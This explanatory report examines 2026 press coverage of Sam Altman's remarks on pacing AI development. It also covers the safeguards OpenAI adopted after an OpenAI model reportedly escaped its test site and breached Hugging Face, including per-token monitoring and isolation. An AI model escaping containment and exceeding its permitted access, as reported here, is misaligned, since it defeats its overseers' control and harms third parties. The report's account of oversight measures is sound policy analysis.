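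According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. This gave OpenAI another reason for caution, which a better-secured test site would not have removed.

### Which safeguards cost time

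Ha's objection implies that a lab could become much safer without going any slower. That is true of only some safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed after the breach in enough detail to tell which ones.

The improvements that slow research least are organisational. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had overlooked several warnings before the breach, and getting a warning to the people who can act on it takes no time from research. Delangue's transparency takes up investigators' and lawyers' time, but it doesn't interrupt training runs either.

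OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work therefore continues most of the time, but the monitoring uses computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If a lab used a fixed stock of chips only for monitored inference, about five-sixths of the capacity would be left for the work itself. The loss across a whole lab would be smaller because much of training is not inference,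 and a rich lab can buy more chips. Monitoring does slow the work, but fairly little for the security it provides.

Isolation was more expensive, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August, it had still not moved a significant number of the workloads involving Astra to the new environments.

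Much of that delay came from doing the work late. A lab that had built its test sites this way from the start would have done the engineering earlier and had far less to halt in July. Ha's case is strongest here, since the breach slowed OpenAI down more than good security would have. Good security would still take extra work, because strict isolation presumably makes every experiment harder to set up, and the standard has to rise with each more capable model.

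Other safeguards require waiting. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. That evidence is useful only if it arrives before the run starts. More staff and chips might shorten the wait, and other research can continue in the meantime, but a lab that starts the run on schedule regardless of the test results has not really adopted the safeguard.

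Anthropic later provided two more cases, which Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Security and alignment are the kind of guardrails Ha would prefer to talk about, yet Anthropic found that it needed a delay to build them, even though it was not responding to a particular security incident.

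Guardrails go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Adam Gleave, chief executive of the safety organisation FAR.AI, who thought OpenAI's new measures, if implemented well, were "probably enough" to stop the current generation of agents from causing harm. But he wanted to know how the company would keep up as capabilities grew. In a September essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that he did not believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If safeguards improve more slowly than models do, even a lab with good intentions about guardrails will eventually have models it cannot contain if it refuses to discuss speed.

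The opposite mistake is to assume that slowing down is itself a safeguard. "Pacing buys time, not safety," Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told reporters, in a remark eWeek also quotes. A lab that waited six weeks and fixed nothing would face the same risks at the end as at the beginning. Ha is right that people debating whether to go faster or slower tend not to ask what the time is for.

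Altman's stated purpose, giving society time to harden, is the hardest to achieve without changing the speed of AI development, because most of the work falls to people outside the labs. The proposal that labs spend as much on defence as on dangerous capabilities would help, and it is close to the different path Ha was asking for. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, which could shorten the time defenders need. But a hospital will still have to test each fix and install it, on its own schedule, on machines it can't easily switch off.

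## How did other news outlets describe the remarks?

Newspapers gave the same report from the news agency AFP different headlines. The Standard in Hong Kong kept Altman's uncertainty in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. The Inquirer in the Philippines ran almost the same text under the headline *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*. The headline furthest from his words was probably The Motley Fool's *Sam Altman Told the White House He Supports Slowing AI Development*, written for investors. Few outlets besides TechCrunch called the remarks a reversal, and several treated Altman as a minor figure in a story about other people.

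### The reversal label

Forkast made the claim most directly. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, wrote that the breach had forced Altman "to reverse his position on development speed". Park is apparently a program, since the site calls Park a "Forkast mind" and advertises "12 minds reporting".

Forkast's article relies on Altman's complaint that the 2023 pause letter lacked nuance about "where we need the pause". This is weak evidence, because the phrase seems to accept that a pause might be needed somewhere. Forkast could have made a better case from Altman's 2025 testimony.

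The label spread partly through a business newsletter. Memorandum's *Altman Considers Slowing AI Development*, sent on 29 July, refers to "his shift" and credits TechCrunch for the story. TechCrunch had already used the phrase "change of position" in the line accompanying its headline, as shown in Ground News' *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate*. Ground News, which collects different outlets' coverage of the same event, grouped 11 articles under TechCrunch's headline, although its own summary reported only that development "might need to slow down".

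Axios implied a reversal without using the word. It wrote that the breach had rattled even Altman, whom it called "a leading proponent of AI acceleration." That description fits him better in 2025 than in 2023. The article was mainly about a change of mind across the industry and used Altman as a striking example. Axios also reported that he had felt the incident "viscerally" and that he "later" made the pacing remark on the podcast. A reader could wrongly infer from "later" that his worry had grown over several days, but both statements come from the same interview.

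The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* that Altman had acknowledged "for the first time" that AI development might need pacing. This is wrong. Seven weeks earlier, Gizmodo had covered his and Pachocki's call for an organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, and had remarked that such calls were growing. Whether Altman reversed himself is harder to check, because it depends on how much weight one gives to his various earlier statements.

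The Hallucination HQ, a satirical newsletter written with AI assistance, soon joked about the idea of a reversal in two issues, both of which credit TechCrunch. *Sam Altman discovers the brakes* (2026), published on 29 July, said he was "ready to slow down" after years of sprinting. *Sam Altman finds the brakes* (2026), published on 3 August, said he was "now calling for the industry to slow down" and referred to "the pivot". The joke depends on readers already thinking of Altman as a man in a hurry, and is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

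### Altman as a supporting figure

Several American outlets led with the employees' Pacing the Frontier statement. Nolan does not discuss Altman's remarks in Fortune's 29 July article about the statement, but he quoted the podcast in a separate article. The photograph in the 29 July article shows Altman with Donald Trump and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, above a caption about AI leaders calling for the government to help pace development.

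CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) turns to Altman in its seventh paragraph, reporting that he "suggested it may be time to slow down" and then quoting his sentence in full. The paraphrase is close, but "it may be time" suggests that the moment for slowing down might already have come, while Altman's "we may have to" leaves the date open.

CBS News also put the workers in its headline, and its opening mentions Altman only because he was meeting officials in Washington that week. But his name is in the article's web address, and the description for search engines and social media names him before "other AI leaders" who "support pacing". CBS presumably expected people to search for the story by his name.

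Outlets that combined the two stories often overstated the employees' request in their headlines, with CNN and CBS both describing it as a call for a slowdown. Nolan was more careful, writing that the statement "does not ask any company to slow down at the moment", and quoted Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause". SiliconANGLE made this distinction in its headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Euronews (2026) quoted the statement's request for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier".

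In an article about people demanding a slowdown, Altman's sentence beginning "we may have to" makes him look like another supporter, even if the quote is accurate. AFP partly countered this impression by reporting that he had not signed the petition.

Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) presented a disagreement between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the petition, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained in the Wall Street Journal about a discourse "so filled with doom". The short item quoted Altman on the incident but omitted his pacing remark, and it did not mention that anyone thought he had switched sides.

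The Guardian published an opinion piece by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee. According to AInauten's summary, *I worked at OpenAI. Here’s how tech companies can prepare*, Brundage also started from the employees' request and argued that longer development cycles would not necessarily make a company lose the race.

### An optimistic Altman

Some accounts of the same interview gave a very different impression of Altman's mood. In China, the financial site Wall Street News published Long Yue's (龙玥) article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"). The headline also mentions distillation, how near artificial general intelligence is, and a ChatGPT-like moment for robots in two or three years. The summary at the top mentions neither the breach nor pacing.

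Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Altman said it was not among his ten biggest worries, because OpenAI could cover its training costs with the income from running models for customers. Chinese readers had good reason to care. Park reports that Amodei had called on 27 July for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in a policy framework that also proposed banning the sale of powerful chips to China.

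The pacing remark comes in the fourth of the Chinese article's six sections, after one on OpenAI's purchases of computing power, in which Altman says the company had not bet big enough. The breach came up only briefly in the interview. The article gave it proportionally more space but did not treat it as the main subject.

Memorandum's issue of 29 July described the interview in two ways. Its title and first news item were about Altman's remark on pacing. Further down, the newsletter recommended the interview as a discussion of OpenAI's narrower focus, the race for computing power and "why demand for intelligence seems uncapped", without mentioning that Altman had talked about going slower.

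AFP also quoted Altman from another podcast, Relentless, released three days before the interview, in which he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." AFP explained the singularity as a hypothetical moment when technology surpasses human intelligence and control. The two remarks are compatible, since someone who thinks AI is advancing extraordinarily fast has more reason to want time to adapt. But together they make it harder to see Altman as having recently joined those urging caution, and AFP did not describe him that way.

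### The wording side by side

The table compares twelve articles. Nearly all are in English, most are American, two carry the same AFP text, and none comes from Reuters or the New York Times. The proportions are therefore a poor guide to the coverage as a whole. The table also omits Bloomberg's report of Altman's remarks to journalists in Washington, which SmarterX quotes. Outlets change headlines after publication, and the table gives one version of each.

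| Outlet | Date, 2026 | Headline | Verb for Altman's position | "May have to" in the text | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Standard, from AFP | Week of 28 July | "AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn" | "Argued" that developers "might need to" brake | Yes | No |
| AFP, in the Inquirer | Week of 28 July | "AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare" | The same | Yes | No |
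| Long, Wall Street News | After the podcast | "Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year …" (translated) | "Raised" a deeper question (translated) | Yes, in Chinese | No |
| Semafor | 29 July | "AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development" | None for him; OpenAI "backed" the petition | No | No |
| CNN | 29 July | "Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown …" | "Suggested" | Yes | No |
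| Nolan, Fortune | 29 July | "More than 1,200 AI workers … are asking for Washington's help building an AI slowdown plan" | None | No | No |
| CBS News | 29 July | "Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development" | "Support", in the description | Not in the description or opening | Not in the description or opening |
| NDTV | 29 July | "Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development" | "Back", "called for", "acknowledged" | Yes | No, but "in a first" |
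| Memorandum | 29 July | "Altman Considers Slowing AI Development" | "Considers", "signals openness" | Paraphrased | "His shift" |
| Axios | 30 July | "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown" | "Discussed" the "need" to slow | Yes | Implied |
| Park, Forkast | 30 July | "Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development …" | "Calls for" | Yes | Yes |
| The Motley Fool | After the Washington visit | "Sam Altman Told the White House He Supports Slowing AI Development …" | "Supports" | Paraphrased | Implied |

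Seven of the twelve outlets quote the conditional sentence and two more paraphrase it, but only The Standard's headline includes a "may". Most of the journalists and editors therefore knew Altman had hedged, and they left the hedge out mainly in the headlines.

### From "may have to" to "calls for"

Outlets changed Altman's sentence in two ways, sometimes both at once. Some dropped "may", which turned a possibility into a demand. Some, including careful ones, replaced "pace" with "slow". The Chinese article keeps the "may" but uses a verb that means to slow down. Altman had chosen the softer word, but "slow" fairly describes what pacing would do if it worked, since a limit that never held anything back would be pointless.

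The headlines on AFP's story differ in who raises the idea of a slowdown and how firmly. One version in Ground News' list attributes it to Altman alone and keeps it tentative: "OpenAI CEO: AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare". The Standard's headline keeps "may be needed" but attributes the warning to "leaders". In the Inquirer's headline, the leaders "call for" a slowdown. The article text hardly differs between versions. AFP says the petition asks for help to slow the release of advanced models, but it asks for tools to pace automated AI development. AFP also reports that OpenAI had paused its "testing", while Altman had said "training".

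NDTV went through a similar sequence on a single page. The body of the article says AI development "may need to be paced". The introductory line says Altman is calling for pacing, and the headline says he and the others back slowing. The picture caption describes AI's biggest leaders as "now calling for a slow down". A reader starting at the top would see the strongest version before reaching the accurate one.

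Reports of Altman's comments in Washington changed in the same way, but over a longer period. Axios reported on 30 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. The quotation marks showed that "need" was his word, though he had spoken of a need to "pace" development. Axios (2026) repeated the line without the quotation marks in a piece for Seattle readers on 5 August. Both articles quote him immediately afterwards, so an attentive reader could correct the paraphrase.

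The stronger wording did not always come from software. Forkast's apparently automated article does describe Altman as "calling for" pacing, but OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026) describes the employees' statement more strongly in its title than in its summary, which is marked as AI-generated. The summary describes support for "mechanisms for intentionally controlling the pace" of development, which is much closer to what the petition asks for.

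The Motley Fool's headline combined both changes and added a third, presenting a discussion with officials as Altman telling the White House that he supported a slowdown. The headline may not have come from Axios, since Semafor had separately reported that Altman supported legislation to slow AI development. The article's key points are milder, stating that development "may need to slow down" when safety and security cannot keep up. But an investor who read only the headline would have thought Altman endorsed slowing AI on the same visit to Washington in which he rejected the word "deceleration".

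## Did commentators think he meant it?

Most commentators who addressed the question believed that the breach had shaken Altman. They were less sure that the feeling would last, or that it was his only reason for speaking. Some thought he was responding to pressure from Washington and from his own staff, while others thought regulation would suit OpenAI. Sean O'Kane, on TechCrunch's Equity podcast, thought Altman could say such things because OpenAI was in less of a hurry than Anthropic to go public.

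These explanations could all be true at once, since an executive who is really frightened may also notice that his fear is convenient. Finding a motive for Altman therefore doesn't show he was insincere. It is more useful to ask what each motive would lead him to do that the others would not.

### Alarm after the breach

O'Kane's co-host Kirsten Korosec gave the simplest explanation. Ha's *Sam Altman and AI’s decel debate* quotes her as saying the breach "probably spooked him". Altman had said much the same about himself, but he would have had reason to say it even if it were false.

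The halt in training is better evidence that Altman meant it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought it could be a big step that cut into OpenAI's product cycle and profits. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some had called the breach a marketing stunt, presumably because a model that can break into another company is impressive. Alexander told people who saw the affair as publicity that OpenAI would not invent an incident that forced it to stop training.

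How much the pause proves depends on what OpenAI stopped. Alexander noted that Altman had not said whether it covered one model or all of them, and promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway. Semafor understood Altman to mean only the model involved in the breach. That model was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to sell, so giving it up would be a fairly small sacrifice. In August, OpenAI said other training runs had been delayed, so the halt now looks like a bigger sacrifice than it did in July. But any company with a leaky test site would have had to stop using it, whatever its chief executive felt. The pause is good evidence against the publicity theory, but weaker evidence that Altman had changed his mind.

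Alexander also found Altman's surprise hard to accept. Altman had read the literature on AI risk, in which a model breaking out to reach its goal is a standard prediction, and Alexander wrote that he would have trusted Altman more if Altman had said he saw it coming. Alexander's explanation was that most people do not accept an obvious problem until it happens. That is plausible, but Altman and Pachocki had already written about slowing frontier development seven weeks before the podcast, so the breach can't have given him the idea. At most, it explains why he brought it up when he did, and with so much feeling.

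If OpenAI was holding back mainly out of alarm, it should have continued after it had repaired its sandboxes and reporters had lost interest, and in ways that outsiders would not have noticed. In August thezvi gave a mixed early reading in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He was "very glad they are consciously slowing development down", but he wrote that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still intended to push for the release of Astra, its next major model, soon. OpenAI could do both, because a lab can sell a finished model while it delays training the next one. Altman's alarm may also have been narrower than his sentence suggested. If he was mainly worried about containment, he could reasonably stop worrying once it worked.

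### Pressure from Washington and from staff

Alexander guessed that politics also played a part, and that Altman was perhaps trying to please both the safety-minded faction inside OpenAI and the Trump administration. Semafor noted the timing, reporting that OpenAI "changed tack" days before the White House's 1 August deadline for an AI safety framework. An executive order in June had set that deadline, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The White House had already sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, thezvi reports, and members of Congress were introducing their own bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in a crisis, with fines of up to roughly $20 million a day.

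Altman also wanted something from the officials he was meeting. Axios reported that his main topic with the administration was a preview of Astra. OpenAI hoped to release Astra, its most powerful model, and had admitted days earlier that another model had escaped, so it had an obvious reason to sound responsible. Talking about pacing committed OpenAI to little, because Altman wanted the government, not any single company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

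Axios quoted two OpenAI employees who had signed the Pacing the Frontier statement and were less restrained than Altman. Leo Gao compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed. If Altman had dismissed the idea that week, he would have publicly contradicted his head of research, and researchers of that standing can easily find work at a rival.

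But the staff may not have been pressing him. Alexander mentions a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the statement, and that their chief executives held off signing so that it would look more like a grassroots effort and less like an antitrust problem. He gives the theory perhaps a 30% chance.

Washington was not pushing in a single direction either. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still co-chair of his council of science advisers, opposed slowing down. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his warning of 17 July about "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria". Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) reports that Trump floated further controls, but it dates from 30 July, two days after the podcast came out. Someone who only wanted to please the administration could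 not have been confident that it would welcome talk of slowing down. This may be why Altman said "pace" and refused the word "deceleration", although a man who sincerely held a moderate view would have chosen the same words.

The contrast between Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and in 2025 gives this explanation some support. If he was mainly responding to pressure, his language should keep following the people with power over him, and soften when the White House or his own researchers lose interest. Alarm would instead lead him to press the administration for limits it didn't want. He did a little of this in September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he said he had expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" after he testified in 2023. But this was a mild complaint for someone who had felt a security incident viscerally, because he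 excused the delay by saying that people find it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

### Regulatory capture

The harshest reading came in a Washington Examiner opinion piece published on 12 August, *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* (2026). The writer compared OpenAI to the owner of a pet that had gone after the neighbour's barbecue, and took Altman's sentence as a plea for regulation made with "feigned altruism". The plea for a monopoly in the headline is the writer's joke. The piece also misquotes Altman as saying "slow" when he said "pace".

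Altman had worried on the podcast that coordination could look like regulatory capture. Critics in July 2026 had a more specific argument for that accusation than the general one about burdening newcomers, and it concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor or switch off a copy on somebody else's computer, so a law requiring either could effectively ban such models. OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, and on 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading American models. A week before the podcast, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that closed labs stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

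Few commentators, however, made the charge against Altman over his podcast remarks. Sacks had complained of "companies seeking regulatory capture" eleven days before the podcast came out. Fortune (2026) reported that when he repeated the charge in August, he directed it at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Others were criticising the employees' statement. The AI Daily Brief lists policy analyst Adam Thierer, who called it outrageous for the two leading American labs to ask for global constraints on the whole sector. Another critic, Suhail, wanted the government to regulate whichever lab shipped an unsafe model and leave the rest of the industry alone.

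The best evidence about Altman himself is an email he sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him (Willison, 2026). Altman wrote that he wanted to release a small language model for people to run on their own computers, and that one advantage was that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". This shows that he had thought about how to discourage newcomers. But his method then was to give a model away, which is nearly the opposite of asking the government to restrict open models.

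OpenAI's defenders could point to its support for open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists the company among the later signatories of a July letter in favour of them, and SiliconANGLE noted that it had released two open-weight models of its own in 2025. thezvi thought little of the letter, writing that its signatories gave up nothing by signing it. He also writes that Leading the Future, a lobbying organisation that works to marginalise AI's sceptics, is in effect funded mainly by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z. If he is right, it would be odd to accuse OpenAI of wanting heavy regulation, though it might still want particular rules that suit it.

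Paul Roetzer of SmarterX objected that people who "just keep screaming regulatory capture" were ignoring too much evidence that the labs really were uneasy about controlling their models. That is fair, but a lab can be uneasy and still draft rules that favour it.

Whether pacing would favour OpenAI depends on the form it takes. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the state of the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. A rule like that would favour whoever was in front. A fixed ceiling on capability would instead help the companies behind, which could catch up while the leaders waited. Altman's sentence is compatible with either, so the charge of regulatory capture is hard to test until he supports a specific rule.

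The details of a bill would be better evidence of Altman's sincerity than another interview. On thezvi's first reading, the full licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act, another of the July bills, would apply only to companies with very large revenues and very large spending on AI. A lab that wanted to keep out newcomers would lobby to lower those thresholds or to add requirements that open-weight models cannot meet, while a lab that was simply frightened would accept a rule that delayed its own training runs and left smaller companies alone.

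Altman has made a similar accusation himself. In September he told Axios that both doomerism "for the sake of trying to have more power" and optimism that ignored the risks were really bad.

### The share listing

O'Kane argued that Altman could "talk this talk" more freely than Anthropic could because OpenAI would not be listing in the next month or two. Investors study what a company's executives say in the months before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic was already talking to bankers and, O'Kane said, had to think about how the market would react. O'Kane thought it smart of Altman to use the advantage, but did not claim to know whether it motivated him.

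He was right that OpenAI was in no hurry. The company confidentially submitted an S-1, the filing that begins a US stock market listing, on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reports that the company had not settled on a date and thought some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". PitchBook adds that 17 days after the filing, advisers reportedly gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to reach that value. Altman reportedly refused to lower the target. The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* notes that OpenAI could then list after Anthropic.

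But on 4 June, Axios reports, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei then signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, which Altman did not sign. Anthropic was closer to selling shares than OpenAI and had still said more about slowing down, which is the opposite of what O'Kane's argument implies. A weaker version of the argument might still hold. Investors already thought of Anthropic as cautious, while the same words from OpenAI were news, and that news would have been less risky for Altman with a listing far off than a few weeks before a sale.

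Cause and effect may also run the other way, with Altman wanting to keep OpenAI private because he expected upheaval. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports a message in which Altman told employees that progress on self-improving AI could delay the IPO, because "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time." The Decoder was unconvinced and suggested that Anthropic's stronger growth and OpenAI's heavy spending were better reasons to wait. The trillion-dollar target would also be a sufficient reason. If the delay was really about price, talk of a coming upheaval could serve as a more dignified explanation.

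OpenAI's eventual public prospectus should be a good test of O'Kane's argument, since investors can sue over misleading statements in it. If it warns buyers that OpenAI may hold back models at the expense of revenue, Altman will have repeated his position where misleading investors carries legal risk. If he stops mentioning pacing as the share sale approaches, O'Kane's argument will look stronger than Anthropic's behaviour suggests.

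### Whether OpenAI could afford it

Korosec asked how OpenAI could pace development and still generate revenue, raise money or have a successful IPO. "I don't know if they can do that," she said. Altman could still have meant what he said, even if OpenAI can't afford to do it.

Outsiders disagree about the size of OpenAI's commitments. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company had committed roughly $600 billion to infrastructure up to 2030, and that it was taking in $2 billion a month earlier in the year. An earlier note by PitchBook (2026) put its infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion. PitchBook worried mainly that the obligations are fixed and the revenue is not, a mismatch it called manageable while growth accelerates and "existential when it does not". Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* quotes a similar opinion, that OpenAI is under pressure to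 raise capital and needs the public markets to fund its losses.

Pacing would make that mismatch worse if OpenAI did it alone. Customers who can get a better model from a competitor may leave, and OpenAI would still owe the same payments on its data centres. Fortune (2026) wrote that by September OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. An AI researcher's blog post, *We Should Slow Down* (2026), said that market competition and the need to pay off their debts drove the two leading companies, and concluded that only government could slow them.

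This is probably the best answer to Korosec. If every lab has to slow down, customers won't have a better model to switch to, and OpenAI could keep much of its revenue without improving its models as quickly. But its investors would still have a problem to the extent that they had paid for growth that only much more capable models could bring.

### More computing power and slower training

Sceptics could point to much in the interview, including the weekly gigawatt of new computing capacity and Altman's view that OpenAI had not bet big enough. The Invest Like the Best show notes also list a 13-second segment called "All the Returns Are at the Frontier". A company that believes this could lose a great deal by letting the frontier stop advancing.

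He had been even more expansive on Relentless the weekend before, when he followed his line about being "in the singularity" with "This is the moment" and predicted that superintelligence would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) quotes him saying OpenAI had "badly undershot" its computing needs because he "got psyched out by the financial markets". That interview came out after OpenAI had disclosed the breach, though he may have recorded it earlier.

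On 27 July, the day before the pacing remark, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) relayed reports that the chipmaker Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio and separately finance the purchase of $350 billion of its own chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% because investors disliked the idea of a supplier financing its customer's orders. Under the smaller agreement announced on 17 August, Nvidia would guarantee up to $105 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes a ten-year lease on a site with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fortune (2026) called the project a test of whether the AI boom could earn enough from outside the industry to justify the industry's spending on itself.

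Eight gigawatts is two months' worth of Altman's plan to add a gigawatt every week. Network World's *OpenAI weighs Nvidia-backed lease for 10 GW Ohio data center campus* (2026) relayed an estimate that the site, which will draw about 10 gigawatts, could cost at least $500 billion at current prices. At around $50 billion a gigawatt, Altman's plan would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, more than a hundred times OpenAI's revenue at the rate Quartz reported. The plan is therefore better evidence of what Altman hopes for than of what OpenAI is about to do. The Ohio site is a firmer commitment, but Network World reported that its first phase was not expected until 2028.

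None of this contradicts the pacing remark by itself, because OpenAI also needs computing power to run ChatGPT and coding agents for its customers. Suppose a lab has ten units of capacity and uses four for training and six for customers. If it doubles its capacity and keeps training at four, it has sixteen units for customers, more than two and a half times as many as before, without training any faster. OpenAI does seem to have been short of capacity for its products. Podcast Alpha reports that the company dropped Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for coding, even though Altman thought Sora "would have been super successful". Safety work, including the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the breach, also needs chips.

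The two aims start to conflict once the machines exist. Chips bought for customers can usually train models too, so a lab with spare capacity can begin a large training run at short notice and at little extra cost. Serving and training also overlap, because reinforcement learning depends on huge numbers of attempts by the model, and producing them is much the same work as answering customers. Agents that do AI research run on the same capacity, so a data centre full of them could speed up frontier progress even if the lab never started a larger training run. A lab that had borrowed on the expectation of rapid growth would also have debt to repay, so it would find it hard to leave chips idle or keep selling last year's model while a competitor sold a better one.

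The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* noted a similar pairing of warning and optimism in two later Axios interviews with Altman. In the first he said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web didn't think either claim was false, but remarked that OpenAI needed people to believe both.

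How OpenAI divides its computing power would be better evidence of Altman's intentions than how much it buys. If total capacity grew quickly while the amount used for frontier training and automated research stayed flat, the expansion would be consistent with pacing. If that amount rose with total capacity, the new data centres would be speeding up frontier AI development, regardless of what Altman felt in July.

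## How did rival companies and AI researchers respond?

Altman spoke of what "we" may have to do, so his remark might have little effect unless other labs agreed. Anthropic came closest to agreeing when it endorsed the employees' Pacing the Frontier statement, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against restricting AI in a newspaper article published on 28 July, the same day as Altman's interview. Neither Amodei nor Zuckerberg was responding to Altman, but Semafor and others soon treated all three as part of one debate.

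### What the statement asks for

The statement's premise is that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories therefore think society may need "the option to buy time", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and called it the most important open letter in years.

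The word "automated" narrows the request to AI systems that do AI research, and leaves open whether the tools would ever apply to ordinary product releases. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now or specify what should trigger one later. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that it also doesn't describe a specific intervention or offer evidence that would convince lawmakers. thezvi thought trying to include these would have been a serious mistake. He is probably right, since every added detail would have given somebody a reason not to sign, but the lack of detail left officials with nothing to draft policy from.

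Many signatories wanted to be able to limit a future acceleration in AI progress, rather than slow it below today's rate. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as thezvi quotes him. They expect automated research to speed up progress enormously. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. If that is what pacing means, headlines about a call for a slowdown were less accurate than they seemed.

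### Who signed

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to Astral Codex Ten. The list of signatories on the statement's website, as copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) on the first day, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from smaller companies. The total was 1,224 the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* soon put it above 1,290, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. Most signatories had evidently signed before the launch.

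The signatories were a modest share of each company's workforce. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprints, divided each company's signatures as of the evening of 28 July by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Those headcounts include people in sales and recruitment, who had less reason to sign. Some supporters also missed the chance to sign, including the researcher who wrote *We Should Slow Down*, who was on holiday.

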